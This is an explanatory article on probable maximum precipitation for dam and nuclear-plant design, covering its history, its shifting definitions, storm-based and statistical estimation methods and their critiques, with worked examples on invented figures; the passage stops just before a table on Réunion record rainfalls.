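# Probable maximum precipitation and physical upper limits on hazards

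## What is a probable maximum, and why do dam engineers use one?

Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is an estimate of the most rain a storm could drop on a given area in a given time. Hydrologists use it to calculate the probable maximum flood (PMF), and engineers design large dams and nuclear power plants to withstand that flood. The practice developed in the United States in the 1930s, and many other countries have since adopted it.

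A dam's spillway is a channel that releases water when the reservoir gets too full. Its main purpose is to keep the dam standing, according to the National Academies' *Extreme Floods and Earthquakes*, a chapter of a 1985 book on dam safety, though many people assume it is there to keep the town downstream dry. In a very large flood, a spillway that works perfectly may send nearly as much water through the town as the river would have without the dam. A collapse can send more, because the stored water is added to the flood.

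In the US national inventory, 16,564 of the 91,750 dams count as "high hazard", meaning that a failure would probably kill people. These counts come from *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review by a committee of 12 experts for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Nearly 82% of the high-hazard dams are earth embankments, which are especially likely to fail if water flows over the top.

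Someone has to decide how large a flood the spillway must handle. Local records are little help because rainfall observations go back between ten and a few hundred years, while the storms that matter to a dam designer may come once in 10,000 years, or once in ten million.

### Depth, probability and return period

Hydrologists measure rain as a depth, the height of water that would cover the ground if none of it ran off or soaked in. A depth means little without a duration and an area. Near Smethport, Pennsylvania, 780 mm fell in 4.5 hours in July 1942, a world record for that duration. There were no standard rain gauges there, so the 780 mm was measured in a mason jar, and surveyors reconstructed the storm from more than 400 readings of containers people had left outside. That depth fell where the rain was heaviest, and the average over a whole river basin would have been lower.

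Thunderstorms give the heaviest rain over small areas for a few hours, and broad weather systems give the heaviest rain over large areas for days. A PMP study therefore produces a set of rainfall depths for each place, typically for durations from 1 to 72 hours and areas from about 3 to 50,000 square kilometres.

The annual exceedance probability (AEP) of a rainfall depth is the chance that rainfall exceeds it in any one year. Its inverse is the return period, so an AEP of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a return period of 10,000 years. The term "return period" misleads people, since two such storms can occur in the same decade.

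Suppose a dam can pass any flood up to the 10,000-year flood and stands for 100 years. The chance of getting through one year without a larger flood is 0.9999. If the years are independent and the climate holds steady, the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 0.99. The chance of at least one larger flood is therefore about 1%. For a dam that can pass only the 100-year flood, the same calculation gives 63%.

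Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) traditionally has no annual exceedance probability (AEP). In 1982, the National Weather Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation agreed on the standard US definition of PMP, which is "theoretically, the greatest depth of precipitation" that is "physically possible" for a given duration, over a storm of a given size, at a particular place and time of year. Hydrologists calculate the probable maximum flood (PMF) by running the PMP through a model of the catchment, the land that drains to the dam, under severe starting conditions such as soaked ground.

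### From the Miami River to a national standard

Before 1900, American dam designers often had little evidence of past floods except high-water marks along the stream. Some designed for twice the largest known flood, according to the National Academies' *Safety of Dams*. Around 1930, engineers began to fit statistical curves to flood records. After floods far larger than the curves could have predicted, engineers lost confidence in the method for rare events.

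Engineers in Ohio had already developed a different approach. In March 1913 a flood devastated the cities along the Miami River, and more than 600 people died across Ohio, Indiana and other states. The Miami Conservancy District, which planned the valley's flood defences, wanted to know the largest rainfall that its basin could receive. Its engineers compiled a catalogue of the great storms of the United States, published in 1916, and worked out which of them could have struck the Miami basin instead. Hydrologists call this method storm transposition. It relies on the fact that where a storm breaks is partly chance, so a storm in one valley is evidence of what could happen in a neighbouring one.

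The search for a largest storm rested on a belief that one existed. Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the time, argued that a small stream cannot produce a Mississippi flood for much the same reason that a barnyard hen cannot lay an egg a yard across.

The dam-building boom of the 1930s led the US government to adopt the idea. The Corps of Engineers took over the Miami catalogue, and in 1937 the US Weather Bureau set up a Hydrometeorology Section to determine "limiting rates of precipitation". Its meteorologists began scaling up each recorded storm to allow for moister air. In 1939 they described their goal as finding the limiting storm, which no combination of meteorological factors could exceed.

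The first report to cover a large region, the United States east of the 105th meridian, followed in 1947. It used the term "maximum possible precipitation" for a depth that "can be reached but not exceeded under known meteorological circumstances". The same passage, reprinted in the National Academies' history of the term, described the figure as an estimate because "the laws limiting precipitation rates are not completely known".

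In 1956 the Weather Bureau changed "maximum possible" to "probable maximum" and stated that the two terms were synonyms. According to a 1960 report, there was enough uncertainty to make the new name "more realistic", and nobody intended the values to change. The method also stayed the same. Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025), in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)*, describe both versions as using historic storms and procedures that raise their rainfall to a plausible maximum. "Probable" therefore expresses doubt about the number and has never referred to a calculated probability.

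Engineers had good reasons to like the result. It gave them a figure that the flood record could not, and it spared them from estimating the frequency of floods nobody had seen. It also had a moral argument behind it, that a dam should not add avoidable danger for people downstream. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, noted in its 1973 manual that the method also brings designs across a region closer to uniform safety and cost. Dams built this way have held up, and the National Academies describe failures from floods beyond the design criteria as "exceedingly rare".

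The current WMO manual, from 2009, defines probable maximum precipitation as the greatest depth "meteorologically possible" for a given duration, over a design watershed or storm area, at a particular place and time of year, "with no allowance made for long-term climatic trends". This definition is the one people usually quote. The manual's two other definitions refer to "modern meteorological conditions" without defining the phrase, so it is unclear whether the maximum applies to today's climate or to an unchanging one.

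### One term for three things

By this point "PMP" could mean any of three things. The first is the theoretical maximum, the greatest depth of precipitation physically possible at a place, if such a limit exists. The second is the operational estimate, the value meteorologists calculate for that limit. The third is a design standard, the depth a regulator tells an engineer to build for.

Estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) have changed a great deal, though the theoretical maximum would stay the same in a steady climate. Between 1947 and 1978, the estimates for the eastern United States rose by 10 to 30%. In one mountain zone of Colorado, the average 24-hour PMP in a 2018 study was 62% lower than the federal estimate of 1988, so at least one of the two was not the true maximum for that zone.

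The design standard is a separate matter because it involves a choice about money and risk. The National Academies pointed out in 1985 that engineers could in principle build spillways for five times the PMF, and that most people would think this excessive. Some US states require certain dams to handle only a fraction of the PMP. Such a rule makes much more sense if PMP is a standard that a regulator can relax than if it is a fact about the atmosphere, since half of a physical limit has no particular significance.

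The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) tried to handle the ambiguity by giving two definitions of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) in its 1973 manual. The "conceptual" definition was the physical limit, and the "operational" one was "the steps followed by hydrometeorologists" in producing answers for engineers. Under the operational definition, a PMP is correct if the meteorologists followed the steps. The 1986 edition added that the resulting figures met the requirements of a design criterion "with virtually no risk of being exceeded", but also stated that there was no objective way to assess their accuracy. The 2009 edition dropped the operational definition.

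A National Academies committee wrote in 1994 that this "dual definition" had "created confusion" and "hindered procedural developments". The 2024 committee repeated the criticism, pointing out that PMP is by definition an upper bound, yet storms can exceed PMP estimates. Some storms have already exceeded them.

Because of this confusion, townspeople who hear "maximum" may conclude that their dam cannot be overwhelmed. The 1985 authors worried about this and warned that engineers may have kept alive a "myth of absolute safety". They cited a Bureau of Reclamation description of the PMF as a flood with "virtually no chance of its being exceeded". The confusion also affects research, though less obviously. If the procedure is part of what PMP means, then a scientist who improves the procedure seems to be estimating something else.

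### The 2024 definition

The 2024 committee proposed removing the upper limit from the definition of PMP. Its definition is the depth of precipitation, for a particular duration, location and area, that has "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", for "a specified climate period".

This definition drops the claim that rainfall has an upper bound, for which the committee found no compelling case in physics or statistics. It also drops the time of year, because the computer simulations the committee wants to use can supply seasonal figures when needed. It adds a probability, so PMP becomes the depth that the largest rainfall of the year has a chosen, tiny chance of exceeding. It also adds a climate, so the PMPs for 2030 and 2080 can differ without either being wrong. The committee kept the definition separate from any method of estimation, which deals with the 1994 complaint.

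The committee did not give a numerical value for "extremely low" and left that choice to public agencies and dam safety officials. Rough assessments put the annual exceedance probability of existing PMP estimates anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The committee kept the word "maximum", although the quantity as now defined can be exceeded.

A probability makes PMP more useful to anyone who weighs risks. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Holman, Verdin and Keeney (2026) note that a single figure like the traditional PMP gives decision makers no information about storms that are extreme but fall short of it. A curve relating rainfall depth to probability does, but someone has to estimate that curve, and a 1-in-a-million depth lies as far beyond the observations as the old maximum did. The new definition describes the number more accurately but doesn't make it easier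 to estimate.

The redefinition is so far only a recommendation. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, is responsible for updating the national estimates. In December 2025, the project page for its *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization* still gave the WMO definition, and its draft engagement strategy listed the redefinition among the topics it still had to discuss with users. NOAA expected to issue the first new estimates by June 2030 if Congress fully funded the work.

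### Three kinds of tail

Whether the old or the new definition is better depends on how the probability of rainfall changes as the depth increases. Statisticians call the part of the distribution that covers the largest depths the tail, and it can take three general forms. With a bounded tail, the probability reaches zero at some finite depth, which is a true maximum. A light tail has no maximum, but larger events become rare very quickly. A heavy tail also has no maximum, and the probability falls so slowly that the next record can be far larger than the last.

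The invented figures below show rainfall depths in millimetres for three places, one with each kind of tail.

| Return period (years) | Bounded | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 350 | 400 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 375 | 500 | 675 |
| 1,000,000 | 388 | 600 | 1,013 |

Each row is ten times rarer than the one above it. With each step down the table, the light column gains 100 mm and the heavy column grows by half. In the bounded column, each increase is half the previous one, so the depth never passes 400 mm. A century of records reaches roughly the first row, where the three places look identical, but a spillway designer cares about the bottom rows.

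In a 1964 handbook, the meteorologist Charles Gilman argued that rainfall must have an upper limit. We can name a depth that rain could never exceed, so there must be a smallest such depth, and that is the probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The argument is valid, but it doesn't indicate how large that depth is. If it were 5,000 mm at some site, the site would have a theoretical maximum that was useless to anyone building a dam there.

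A regulator could also do without a maximum by choosing a probability of failure that society will accept and requiring dams to be designed for the corresponding rainfall depth. The traditional definition of PMP conflated the question of whether rainfall at a given place has a maximum that anyone can find with the question of whether a safe design needs one.

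## How is a PMP calculated from past storms?

To calculate a PMP, meteorologists take the largest storms on record and work out how much rain each could have dropped on a given site if the air had been moister. They adjust each storm separately, and the largest results set the PMP. Engineers still use this procedure wherever they have records of enough extreme storms. Another method is statistical and needs only rain gauge records.

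Suppose a storm drops an average of 500 mm on 1,000 square kilometres in 24 hours, and a dam designer wants to know how much rain it implies for a river basin some distance away. The calculation below gives 605 mm.

### The storm catalogue

The method starts from a storm catalogue, a set of historical storms that meteorologists have analysed in detail. For each storm, they map the rain and tabulate the greatest average depth for each combination of area and duration. The 500 mm above would be one entry in the table. The same storm would have a larger entry for an area of 100 square kilometres and a smaller one for a duration of 6 hours.

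Applied Weather Associates, a consultancy that has produced many of the recent American PMP studies, began its *Probable Maximum Precipitation Study for Virginia* (Kappel, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2015) with hundreds of storms that had exceeded the local 100-year rainfall. It cut the list to 79 storm centres and analysed each one fully, though only a small subset set the PMP anywhere in the state. It analysed the rest as a precaution, because nobody knows at the start how large a storm's adjustments will be, and a moderate storm with large adjustments can produce a higher rainfall estimate than a huge one with small adjustments.

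Storm catalogues are criticised mainly for not being a fair sample of storms. Many of the largest readings come from "bucket surveys" like the one that measured the Smethport storm. At D'Hanis, Texas, investigators used a cattle trough to determine that 560 mm had fallen in 2.75 hours in May 1935. Investigators went there largely because people had died, and to Smethport because the flood had wrecked railways. The National Academies committee points out that rivers elsewhere have reached comparable extremes without anyone measuring the rain. Storms over thinly populated country are especially likely to be missing from the catalogues.

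The surveys also depended on the dam-building budget. World-record rainfalls date from 1935, 1942 and 1947, when the government was building dams and wanted the data. Interest and funding had dwindled by the early 1980s, when the government finished the last major federal dam. Nobody knows how many great storms are missing from the catalogue, and a missing storm can only make the PMP too low.

The storm records in the catalogue look fairly reliable. At Smethport, for example, the river flows and hillside debris flows were as extreme as the rainfall readings. Weather radar has also made great storms much harder to miss. Meteorologists used radar to reconstruct a June 1995 storm at Rapidan, Virginia, which now sets the PMP for short durations and small areas in its region. But radar estimates of extreme rain still need correcting against ground measurements, and radar can't recover storms missed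 in earlier decades.

### Moisture maximization

Meteorologists justify scaling up a storm's rainfall for moister air with an identity for rain from rising air:

P = E · q · w · D

P is the depth of rain, q is the moisture in the air, w is the speed at which the air rises, and D is the duration. E is the precipitation efficiency, the share of the rising moisture that reaches the ground as rain. If each cubic metre of air holds 15 grams of vapour and rises at 1 metre per second, 15 grams pass upwards through each square metre every second. Over an hour that comes to 54 kilograms per square metre, or 54 mm of rain if the efficiency is 1.

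To find the largest possible P, we would like the largest possible value of each factor. The designer chooses D, and weather stations have long records of moisture. Efficiency is close to 1 in the heaviest storms, and can briefly exceed 1 when winds carry in raindrops from the sides. The difficulty was w, because nobody could measure updrafts inside storms when meteorologists developed the method. They inferred the updraft from the rain instead. Dividing both sides of the identity by q gives:

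E · w · D = P ÷ q

A storm's rainfall divided by its moisture is therefore a measure of its power. Now suppose that one storm in the catalogue was as powerful as any storm the region can produce. If that storm had also had the most moisture possible, its rainfall would have been the maximum:

PMP = observed rainfall × maximum moisture ÷ storm moisture

Meteorologists measure the moisture as precipitable water, the depth of water that would result if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. Suppose the invented storm had 60 mm of precipitable water and the local maximum is 75 mm. The factor is 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25, so the storm's 500 mm of rainfall becomes 625 mm.

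The derivation works only if the catalogue contains a storm of nearly maximum power, a condition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as difficult to test. It also requires moisture and power to be independent, so that a storm with 25% more vapour keeps the same updraft and efficiency and drops exactly 25% more rain.

In real storms, extra moisture seems to increase rainfall more than proportionally, because condensing vapour releases heat, which can strengthen the updraft and draw in more air. At Holt, Missouri, where 305 mm fell in 42 minutes in 1947, the storm intensified just as the inflowing air became moister. Research that the National Academies committee reviewed suggests that the heaviest one-hour rainfalls increase by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture. At that rate, 25% more moisture would produce roughly 38 to 50% more rain, so the standard factor would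 be too small. Proportional scaling may be roughly right for storms that last a day or more.

More moisture can also reduce the rain at a given spot. Some thunderstorms produce their greatest totals only while the edge of the cold air beneath them stays in one place, and a slight change in moisture can make that edge move. *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems* (2026) lists proportional scaling of rainfall with moisture among several PMP assumptions that simulations have shown to be generally invalid.

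Ben Alaya, Zwiers and Zhang (2018), in *Probable Maximum Precipitation*, found evidence that the standard estimates are too high. They used 50 years of North American weather simulated by a climate model to examine whether extreme efficiency and extreme precipitable water tend to occur together. The standard method gave about the same answer as assuming that the two extremes always coincide. In the simulation the link was weaker, and the standard estimates were on average 15% larger than estimates that allowed for this. This result is compatible with the findings about one-hour rainfall, because a moister storm may drop disproportionately more rain even if the most efficient storms rarely get the moistest air.

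The National Academies committee's most favourable description of moisture maximization is "a plausible engineering safety factor". That defence is reasonable if the aim is a cautious design, because a safety factor doesn't have to follow from the physics of storms. But it does have to be large enough, and the one-hour results suggest that it may not be for short storms.

#### Where the moisture figures come from

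Direct measurements of the moisture above a historical storm are rare, so analysts usually work from the dew point at the ground, the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour starts to condense. They trace the air that fed the storm back to its source, choose weather stations there and average their dew point readings. They then use a standard table to convert the average into precipitable water, assuming that the whole column of air is saturated.

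These choices matter because a 1°F difference in the storm's dew point changes the factor by about 5%. For a 1963 storm at David City, Nebraska, Kappel and colleagues obtained a dew point of about 73°F by averaging over the six hours when moist air was flowing into the storm. The older federal method, which used the lowest reading in a 12-hour window, gave 66.5°F. For a hurricane in June 1972, rain along the coast had spoiled the dew point readings, so they used sea surface temperatures. Several locations were plausible, and they checked that the resulting factors were reasonable before choosing one.

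The maximum moisture isn't a physical limit either. For air from over land, the Virginia study used the dew point with a 100-year return period, for a date two weeks closer to the warm season than the storm's date. For air from over the ocean, it used a sea temperature with a return period of about 40 years. The National Academies committee saw no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

Kappel and colleagues reply that computer reconstructions of past winds now remove much of the subjectivity, because another analyst can rerun them. But they describe the reconstructions they used, which go back only to 1948, as a general guide.

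Most American studies also cap the moisture factor at 1.5. If the invented storm had held only 45 mm of precipitable water, the ratio would be 1.67, and the cap would reduce the result from 833 mm to 750 mm. The National Academies committee found no clear justification for the value of 1.5. Practitioners argue that a storm with more than 50% extra rain would probably be a different kind of storm. This is a good reason to have some cap, but not to choose 1.5 over 1.3 or 1.8. It also implies that a storm's behaviour depends on its moisture, which contradicts an assumption of the derivation.

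### Storm transposition and the Smethport boundary

A basin may have had no great storm of its own, so meteorologists treat storms from similar country nearby as if they had occurred over the basin. This method is called storm transposition, and hydrologists describe it as trading space for time.

Moving the storm requires another moisture correction. If precipitable water reaches at most 66 mm at the new site, compared with 75 mm where the storm occurred, the factor is 66 ÷ 75 = 0.88, and 625 mm of rain becomes 550 mm. The 75 cancels out, since 500 × 75/60 × 66/75 = 500 × 66/60. Unless the cap applies, the combined correction depends only on the moisture of the original storm and the maximum at the new site.

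Deciding how far a storm may travel is much harder. In July 1916 a storm in the mountains of North Carolina dropped far more rain than any in the Miami Conservancy District's catalogue. The District's engineers left it out on the grounds that "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier". That was a judgement, though it may well have been right, and meteorologists still make these decisions in much the same way.

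The Smethport storm shows how much can depend on such a decision. Its transposition region in the 1978 federal estimates is a strip about 1,600 km long, from northern Alabama to central New York. The eastern boundary runs near the western crest of the Appalachians, again because such storms supposedly cannot cross the mountains. The National Academies committee calls the boundary plausible but says nobody has presented compelling scientific arguments for it.

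Over large parts of the eastern United States, the PMP for durations of less than a day depends heavily on whether a site lies inside the Smethport region, because a PMP comes from the largest adjusted storm and not from an average. Suppose that the Smethport storm, whose rainfall was measured partly with a mason jar, gives 700 mm at some site and the next largest storm gives 450 mm. If a meteorologist redraws the boundary so that the site falls just outside it, the PMP drops by 250 mm, although nothing about the site or its weather has changed.

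For Virginia, Kappel and colleagues divided the state into seven zones according to terrain, climate and ecology, then met with a review board to decide which zones each storm could reach. They acknowledged that this method counts a storm either fully or not at all at a given site, although real weather changes gradually from place to place. When in doubt, they applied a storm's rainfall farther away than the evidence might justify, which makes the PMP higher. The best defence of the procedure is that errors of this kind add expense without endangering people.

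The analysts also revised some of the limits after trial runs gave values that looked too high or too low. Checking for absurd results is sensible, but revising the limits this way lets their expectations influence an estimate that is supposed to test those expectations.

The type of storm affects the boundary too. In 2021, the remnants of Hurricane Ida brought PMP-sized rain to the northeastern United States over periods of less than four hours. A meteorologist could reasonably classify that storm as tropical, as an ordinary large weather system or as a local thunderstorm, and the choice would change the PMP wherever the storm might be transposed. Some hydrologists avoid a single yes-or-no decision by moving storms around at random to estimate probabilities.

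### Adjusting for terrain

Mountains force moist air upwards, which brings more rain to the windward side and leaves less moisture for the far side. A storm moved from flat country to a mountainside therefore needs a further adjustment. Holman and colleagues found that the methods for this adjustment in federal PMP reports vary widely by period and region, and that some reports have none. A federal method from 1988 is meant to separate the rain that a storm would have dropped over flat land from the rain that the mountains added. Recent studies have avoided it because it is so complicated and poorly documented.

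Recent studies instead multiply the storm's rainfall by a ratio, the 100-year rainfall at the new site divided by the 100-year rainfall at the old one. NOAA publishes maps of these values for most of the country. If the invented storm came from a place with a 100-year rainfall of 200 mm and the new site has 220 mm, the factor is 1.1, and 550 mm becomes 605 mm.

The maps are convenient and show the effect of mountains in detail. But nobody has rigorously tested whether the pattern of 100-year rainfall holds for much rarer storms, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. For durations of less than a day, the upper Ohio Valley has lower 100-year rainfall than its surroundings but higher PMP estimates. Rain gauges that record such short periods are sparse, especially high in the mountains. The ratio also depends on which return period analysts choose, so Kappel and colleagues fitted a line to the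 rainfall depths for return periods from 10 to 1,000 years.

Critics also suspect that the method counts differences in moisture twice. Dry air reduces the 100-year rainfall at a site, so the terrain ratio already reflects some of the moisture difference that the factor of 0.88 corrects for. Kappel and colleagues discussed this at length and concluded that double counting was unlikely. They argued that the moisture factor compares the highest moisture each place can have, while the rainfall maps reflect the moisture that actual storms had. The two quantities differ but are surely correlated, so some double counting seems likely.

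The air in the Smethport storm was already so moist that the Virginia study used a moisture factor of only 1.02, compared with 1.10 in the federal estimates. When the analysts moved the storm to the mountains of southwestern Virginia and applied the terrain ratio, the rainfall totals at many sites were far above the world record. After discussions with the review board of a similar study for the Tennessee Valley, they capped the terrain factor at 1.00.

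Their meteorological reasons were defensible. Mountainous terrain had already increased the storm's rainfall, and they had moved the storm about as far as they thought reasonable. But they looked for those reasons after seeing the totals. A PMP should be at least as large as anything on record, so exceeding the record is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

### Envelopment

The designer now has a list of adjusted depths for the site, including 605 mm from the invented storm. Envelopment means drawing a smooth curve over the largest of them. Suppose the largest adjusted depths over 1,000 square kilometres are 400 mm for 6 hours, 420 mm for 12 hours and 605 mm for 24 hours. The 12-hour value looks too low, perhaps because the catalogue contains no great 12-hour storm. A smooth curve through the other two points would pass near 500 mm at 12 hours, and the meteorologist would use that value.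 Meteorologists do the same across areas of different sizes, then smooth the maps so that neighbouring sites have similar PMPs.

The main justification for envelopment is that it partly makes up for the gaps in the catalogue. But it has little basis in physics or statistics, and there are no formal rules for drawing the curves. According to the National Academies committee, the technique has barely changed since the WMO described it in 1973.

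Several recent state studies have dropped this kind of smoothing, which the committee found generally lowers the estimates. Dropping it also leaves abrupt steps at the edges of transposition zones, which are visible on maps for Virginia and Texas. Kappel and colleagues maintain that their procedure includes envelopment because they take the largest depth from any storm for each duration. But in the example above, that would leave the 12-hour value at 420 mm, because taking the largest available value can't fill a gap where the catalogue has no large storm.

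### How much the judgements matter

A few defensible changes to the analyst's choices move the invented storm's result by a surprising amount:

| Choice | Estimate (mm) |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | 605 |
| Storm's dew point 2°F lower | about 665 |
| No moisture correction for the move, to avoid double counting | 688 |
| Terrain factor held to 1.00 | 550 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers this reliance on professional judgement perhaps the most worrying part of the method, because an independent expert may be unable to reproduce the result. The Commission encountered this problem when American nuclear plants reassessed their flood hazards in the 2010s. Of 61 submissions, 26 used site-specific PMP estimates, and one company, Applied Weather Associates, did all the site-specific studies that the Commission reviewed.

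Micovic and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis for Probable Maximum Precipitation estimates*, estimated how much these judgements affect the PMP at La Joie Dam in British Columbia. For each quantity in the calculation that required judgement, they assigned probabilities to a set of possible values. They combined these into a range of possible PMPs and found that the PMP could be more than 40% higher than the single official figure. They recommended that engineers always express a PMP as a range.

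Such a range differs from a confidence interval, which is calculated from a sample. If researchers drew many samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A larger sample gives a narrower interval.

The width of the La Joie range depends on what the experts believed. Suppose three experts put the maximum precipitable water at the invented storm's new site at 63, 66 and 69 mm. Their PMPs would be about 578, 605 and 633 mm. If they discussed it and agreed on 66 mm, the spread would disappear, even though they had learned nothing new about rainfall and the catalogue still lacked the same storms. Another 50 years of observations would not necessarily narrow the range, because the calculation has no rule for reducing uncertainty as more storms are recorded.

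## How does the statistical method get a maximum from rain gauge records?

In the statistical method, an analyst averages the heaviest rainfall of each year at a gauge and adds a large number of standard deviations of those annual maxima. The method does not require a storm catalogue, dew points, or decisions about which storms can cross a mountain range. Hershfield (1961) proposed it in *Estimating the Probable Maximum Precipitation*, and the WMO later made it one of the standard procedures in its manual.

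The formula is:

PMP = mean + K × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the annual maxima vary from year to year, and K is the number of standard deviations added to their mean. Suppose the wettest 24 hours of each year at a gauge average 80 mm, with a standard deviation of 30 mm. If K is 15, the PMP is 80 + 15 × 30 = 530 mm. Each extra unit of K adds 30 mm, so the result depends mostly on K.

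### Where K came from

Hershfield collected annual maxima from 2,645 gauges, about 90% of them in the United States. The records covered 95,000 station-years (a station-year is one year of records from one gauge). For each gauge he calculated K, the number of standard deviations between the largest rainfall and the mean. If the largest rainfall at the invented gauge were 200 mm, its K would be (200 − 80) ÷ 30 = 4. The highest K among the 2,645 gauges was 15, and he used that value for every site. As in storm transposition, the reasoning is that if one gauge has had a storm that far outside its normal range, others could too.

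That highest value came from a record only 10 to 14 years long. None of the 11 records longer than 70 years had a K above 6.5. *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation* (Koutsoyiannis, 1999) suggests that some of the short records produced very high values because a few years of data give poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

Short records also cause an arithmetical problem, because a giant storm inflates the standard deviation used to measure it. With the ordinary formulas, the largest value in a 12-year record can never be more than about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, however much rain falls. Hershfield applied adjustment factors to both the mean and the standard deviation. Koutsoyiannis simulated thousands of records with the same mix of lengths as Hershfield's. The highest K averaged about 7 without the adjustments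 and 19 with them, compared with 17.6 using the true means and standard deviations.

In 1965 Hershfield replaced the single K value of 15 with a chart on which K ranges from 5 to 20. He had found that 15 was too high for places with heavy rainfall and for durations shorter than 24 hours, and too low for dry places. For a 24-hour mean of 80 mm, the chart gives a K of roughly 16, which raises the PMP in the invented example to about 560 mm.

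The adjustment for duration is the adjustment for wetness in another form. Koutsoyiannis showed that Hershfield's curves for one and two hours are practically equivalent to assuming that rainfall depth grows with the square root of duration. On that assumption, a gauge whose one-hour maxima average 80 mm would have 24-hour maxima averaging about 390 mm, which would make the site extremely wet and its K low.

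### From a limit to a rare rainfall

If 15 were close to a physical limit, the highest values of K should cluster just below it. Koutsoyiannis plotted Hershfield's values of K against their probability, on a scale where a light tail forms a straight line and a bounded tail levels off. The points curved upwards, which indicates a heavy tail.

This first plot mixed records of different lengths, and a 60-year record has more chances to catch a great storm than a 15-year one. Koutsoyiannis corrected for this with a standard rule for independent years:

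chance that the largest of n years stays below a value = (chance that one year stays below it)ⁿ

Suppose 90% of 20-year records contain nothing above some value of K. The chance that a single year stays below that value is then the 20th root of 0.9, or 0.9947, which corresponds to a return period of about 190 years. After this correction, the long and short records agreed well up to return periods of about 500 years. They diverged beyond that, but small sample sizes could account for the differences.

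Koutsoyiannis then pooled all the records and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves for annual maxima that can have any of the three kinds of tail. The shape parameter, which sets the kind of tail, was 0.13, and a positive value means a heavy tail. On the fitted curve, K = 15 has a return period of about 60,000 years.

For the invented gauge, the same curve gives these depths:

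| Return period (years) | K | 24-hour rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 186 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 279 |
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 405 |
| 60,000 | 15 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.1 | 802 |

The 530 mm figure is a quantile, not an upper limit: rainfall has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of exceeding it in any year. Hershfield arrived at a K of 15 largely because he had 95,000 station-years of records. The fitted curve suggests that with ten times as many, his highest K would have been about 24. The PMP at the invented gauge would then be 800 mm, even though the rain that falls there would be the same.

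The figure of 60,000 years is uncertain. A simple count would give 95,000 years, since K reached 15 about once in that many station-years. Koutsoyiannis calculated that if the true return period is 60,000 years, there is a 20% chance that none of the 95,000 station-years would exceed 15, so the two figures are compatible. More worryingly, he treated gauges from many climates as one population. When he let the shape parameter vary between gauges in his simulations, the return period of K = 15 ranged from 28,500 to 93,400 years, depending on the assumptions.

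The WMO's 1986 manual mentions values of K between 25 and 30 in the United States and Canada, which are hard to reconcile with any claim that 15 is a limit. The pooled curve may also be too low for some places, because on it a K of 25 is rarer than once in a million years.

Koutsoyiannis also tested the method on the longest rainfall record in Greece, 136 years of daily data from Athens. Hershfield's revised method gives a PMP of 424 mm there, nearly three times the rainfall on the wettest day on record. Koutsoyiannis had fitted a formula that predicts the shape parameter from a gauge's mean annual maximum, and for Athens it gave 0.160. Fitting the distribution directly to the Athens data gave 0.161 by one standard technique and 0.185 by another. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one gauge, and a 136-year record is too short to check a 60,000-year rainfall directly.

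In very wet places, where the mean annual maximum is above 373.5 mm, Koutsoyiannis's formula makes the shape parameter negative, which would imply a finite maximum. He saw no sufficient physical or empirical reason to accept one, and recommended setting the parameter to zero there. Hershfield had only five data points from such places, too few to settle the matter. But Koutsoyiannis's choice rested partly on his view that rainfall has no upper bound.

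His main conclusion is that Hershfield's data give no evidence of a limit. A limit could still exist far above K = 15, where the data would not reveal it.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *A probabilistic approach to the concept of Probable Maximum Precipitation*, extended the argument to moisture maximization. That method also depends on the largest value in a sample, because analysts often take the highest dew point in 50 or more years of records as the maximum. A 200-year record would probably contain a higher one. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis examined long series of dew points and of storm rainfalls scaled up in the standard way, and found no evidence of an upper bound in either.

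### Why engineers still use the method

Hershfield's method is still widely used because many places have rain gauges but few well-studied storms. An engineer needs only a list of annual maxima and can produce an estimate in an afternoon. Two engineers with the same list and chart should get the same answer, whereas with storm transposition they might not.

The statistical method's results sometimes differ greatly from those of the storm-based method. Hershfield reported that they were higher in some cases and lower in others, occasionally by more than a factor of two. Later in the 1960s, appraisals in Canada and the United States found the two methods closely comparable. Even close agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because both methods rely on the largest storms that people happened to measure.

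The method estimates rainfall only at a single point, so a dam designer has to convert the result to a catchment average with a separate relationship between depth and area. It is also least reliable at sites with few years of data, where engineers have little other information to use. A short record gives an unreliable mean and standard deviation, and the formula multiplies any error in the standard deviation by a large K. At the invented gauge, raising the standard deviation from 30 to 36 mm adds 90 mm to the PMP.

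### World records and envelope curves

Another way to look for a maximum is to plot the world's largest recorded rainfalls against their durations and draw a curve, called an envelope curve, just above them. Jennings published a list of world records in 1950, which led researchers to study the curve's shape. Their work again suggested that maximum rainfall grows roughly with the square root of duration.

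A 1994 National Academies report showed such a curve as an apparent upper bound:

R = 16.4 × D^0.48

R is the rainfall in inches and D is the duration in hours. For 24 hours the curve gives 75.4 inches (1,915 mm). Doubling the duration multiplies the depth by about 1.4. The curve closely fitted the records of its time. For 72 hours it gives 3,245 mm, and the world record was 3,240 mm, set during a 1980 cyclone on La Réunion, a mountainous French island in the Indian Ocean.

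In February 2007 Cyclone Gamede passed about 200 km from La Réunion, moved away, made two loops and came back. *World record rainfalls (72-hour and four-day accumulations) at Cratère Commerson, Réunion Island* (Quetelard, Bessemoulin and colleagues, 2009) gives the totals from a gauge at 2,310 metres on the island's volcano. The table compares these totals with the 1994 curve.

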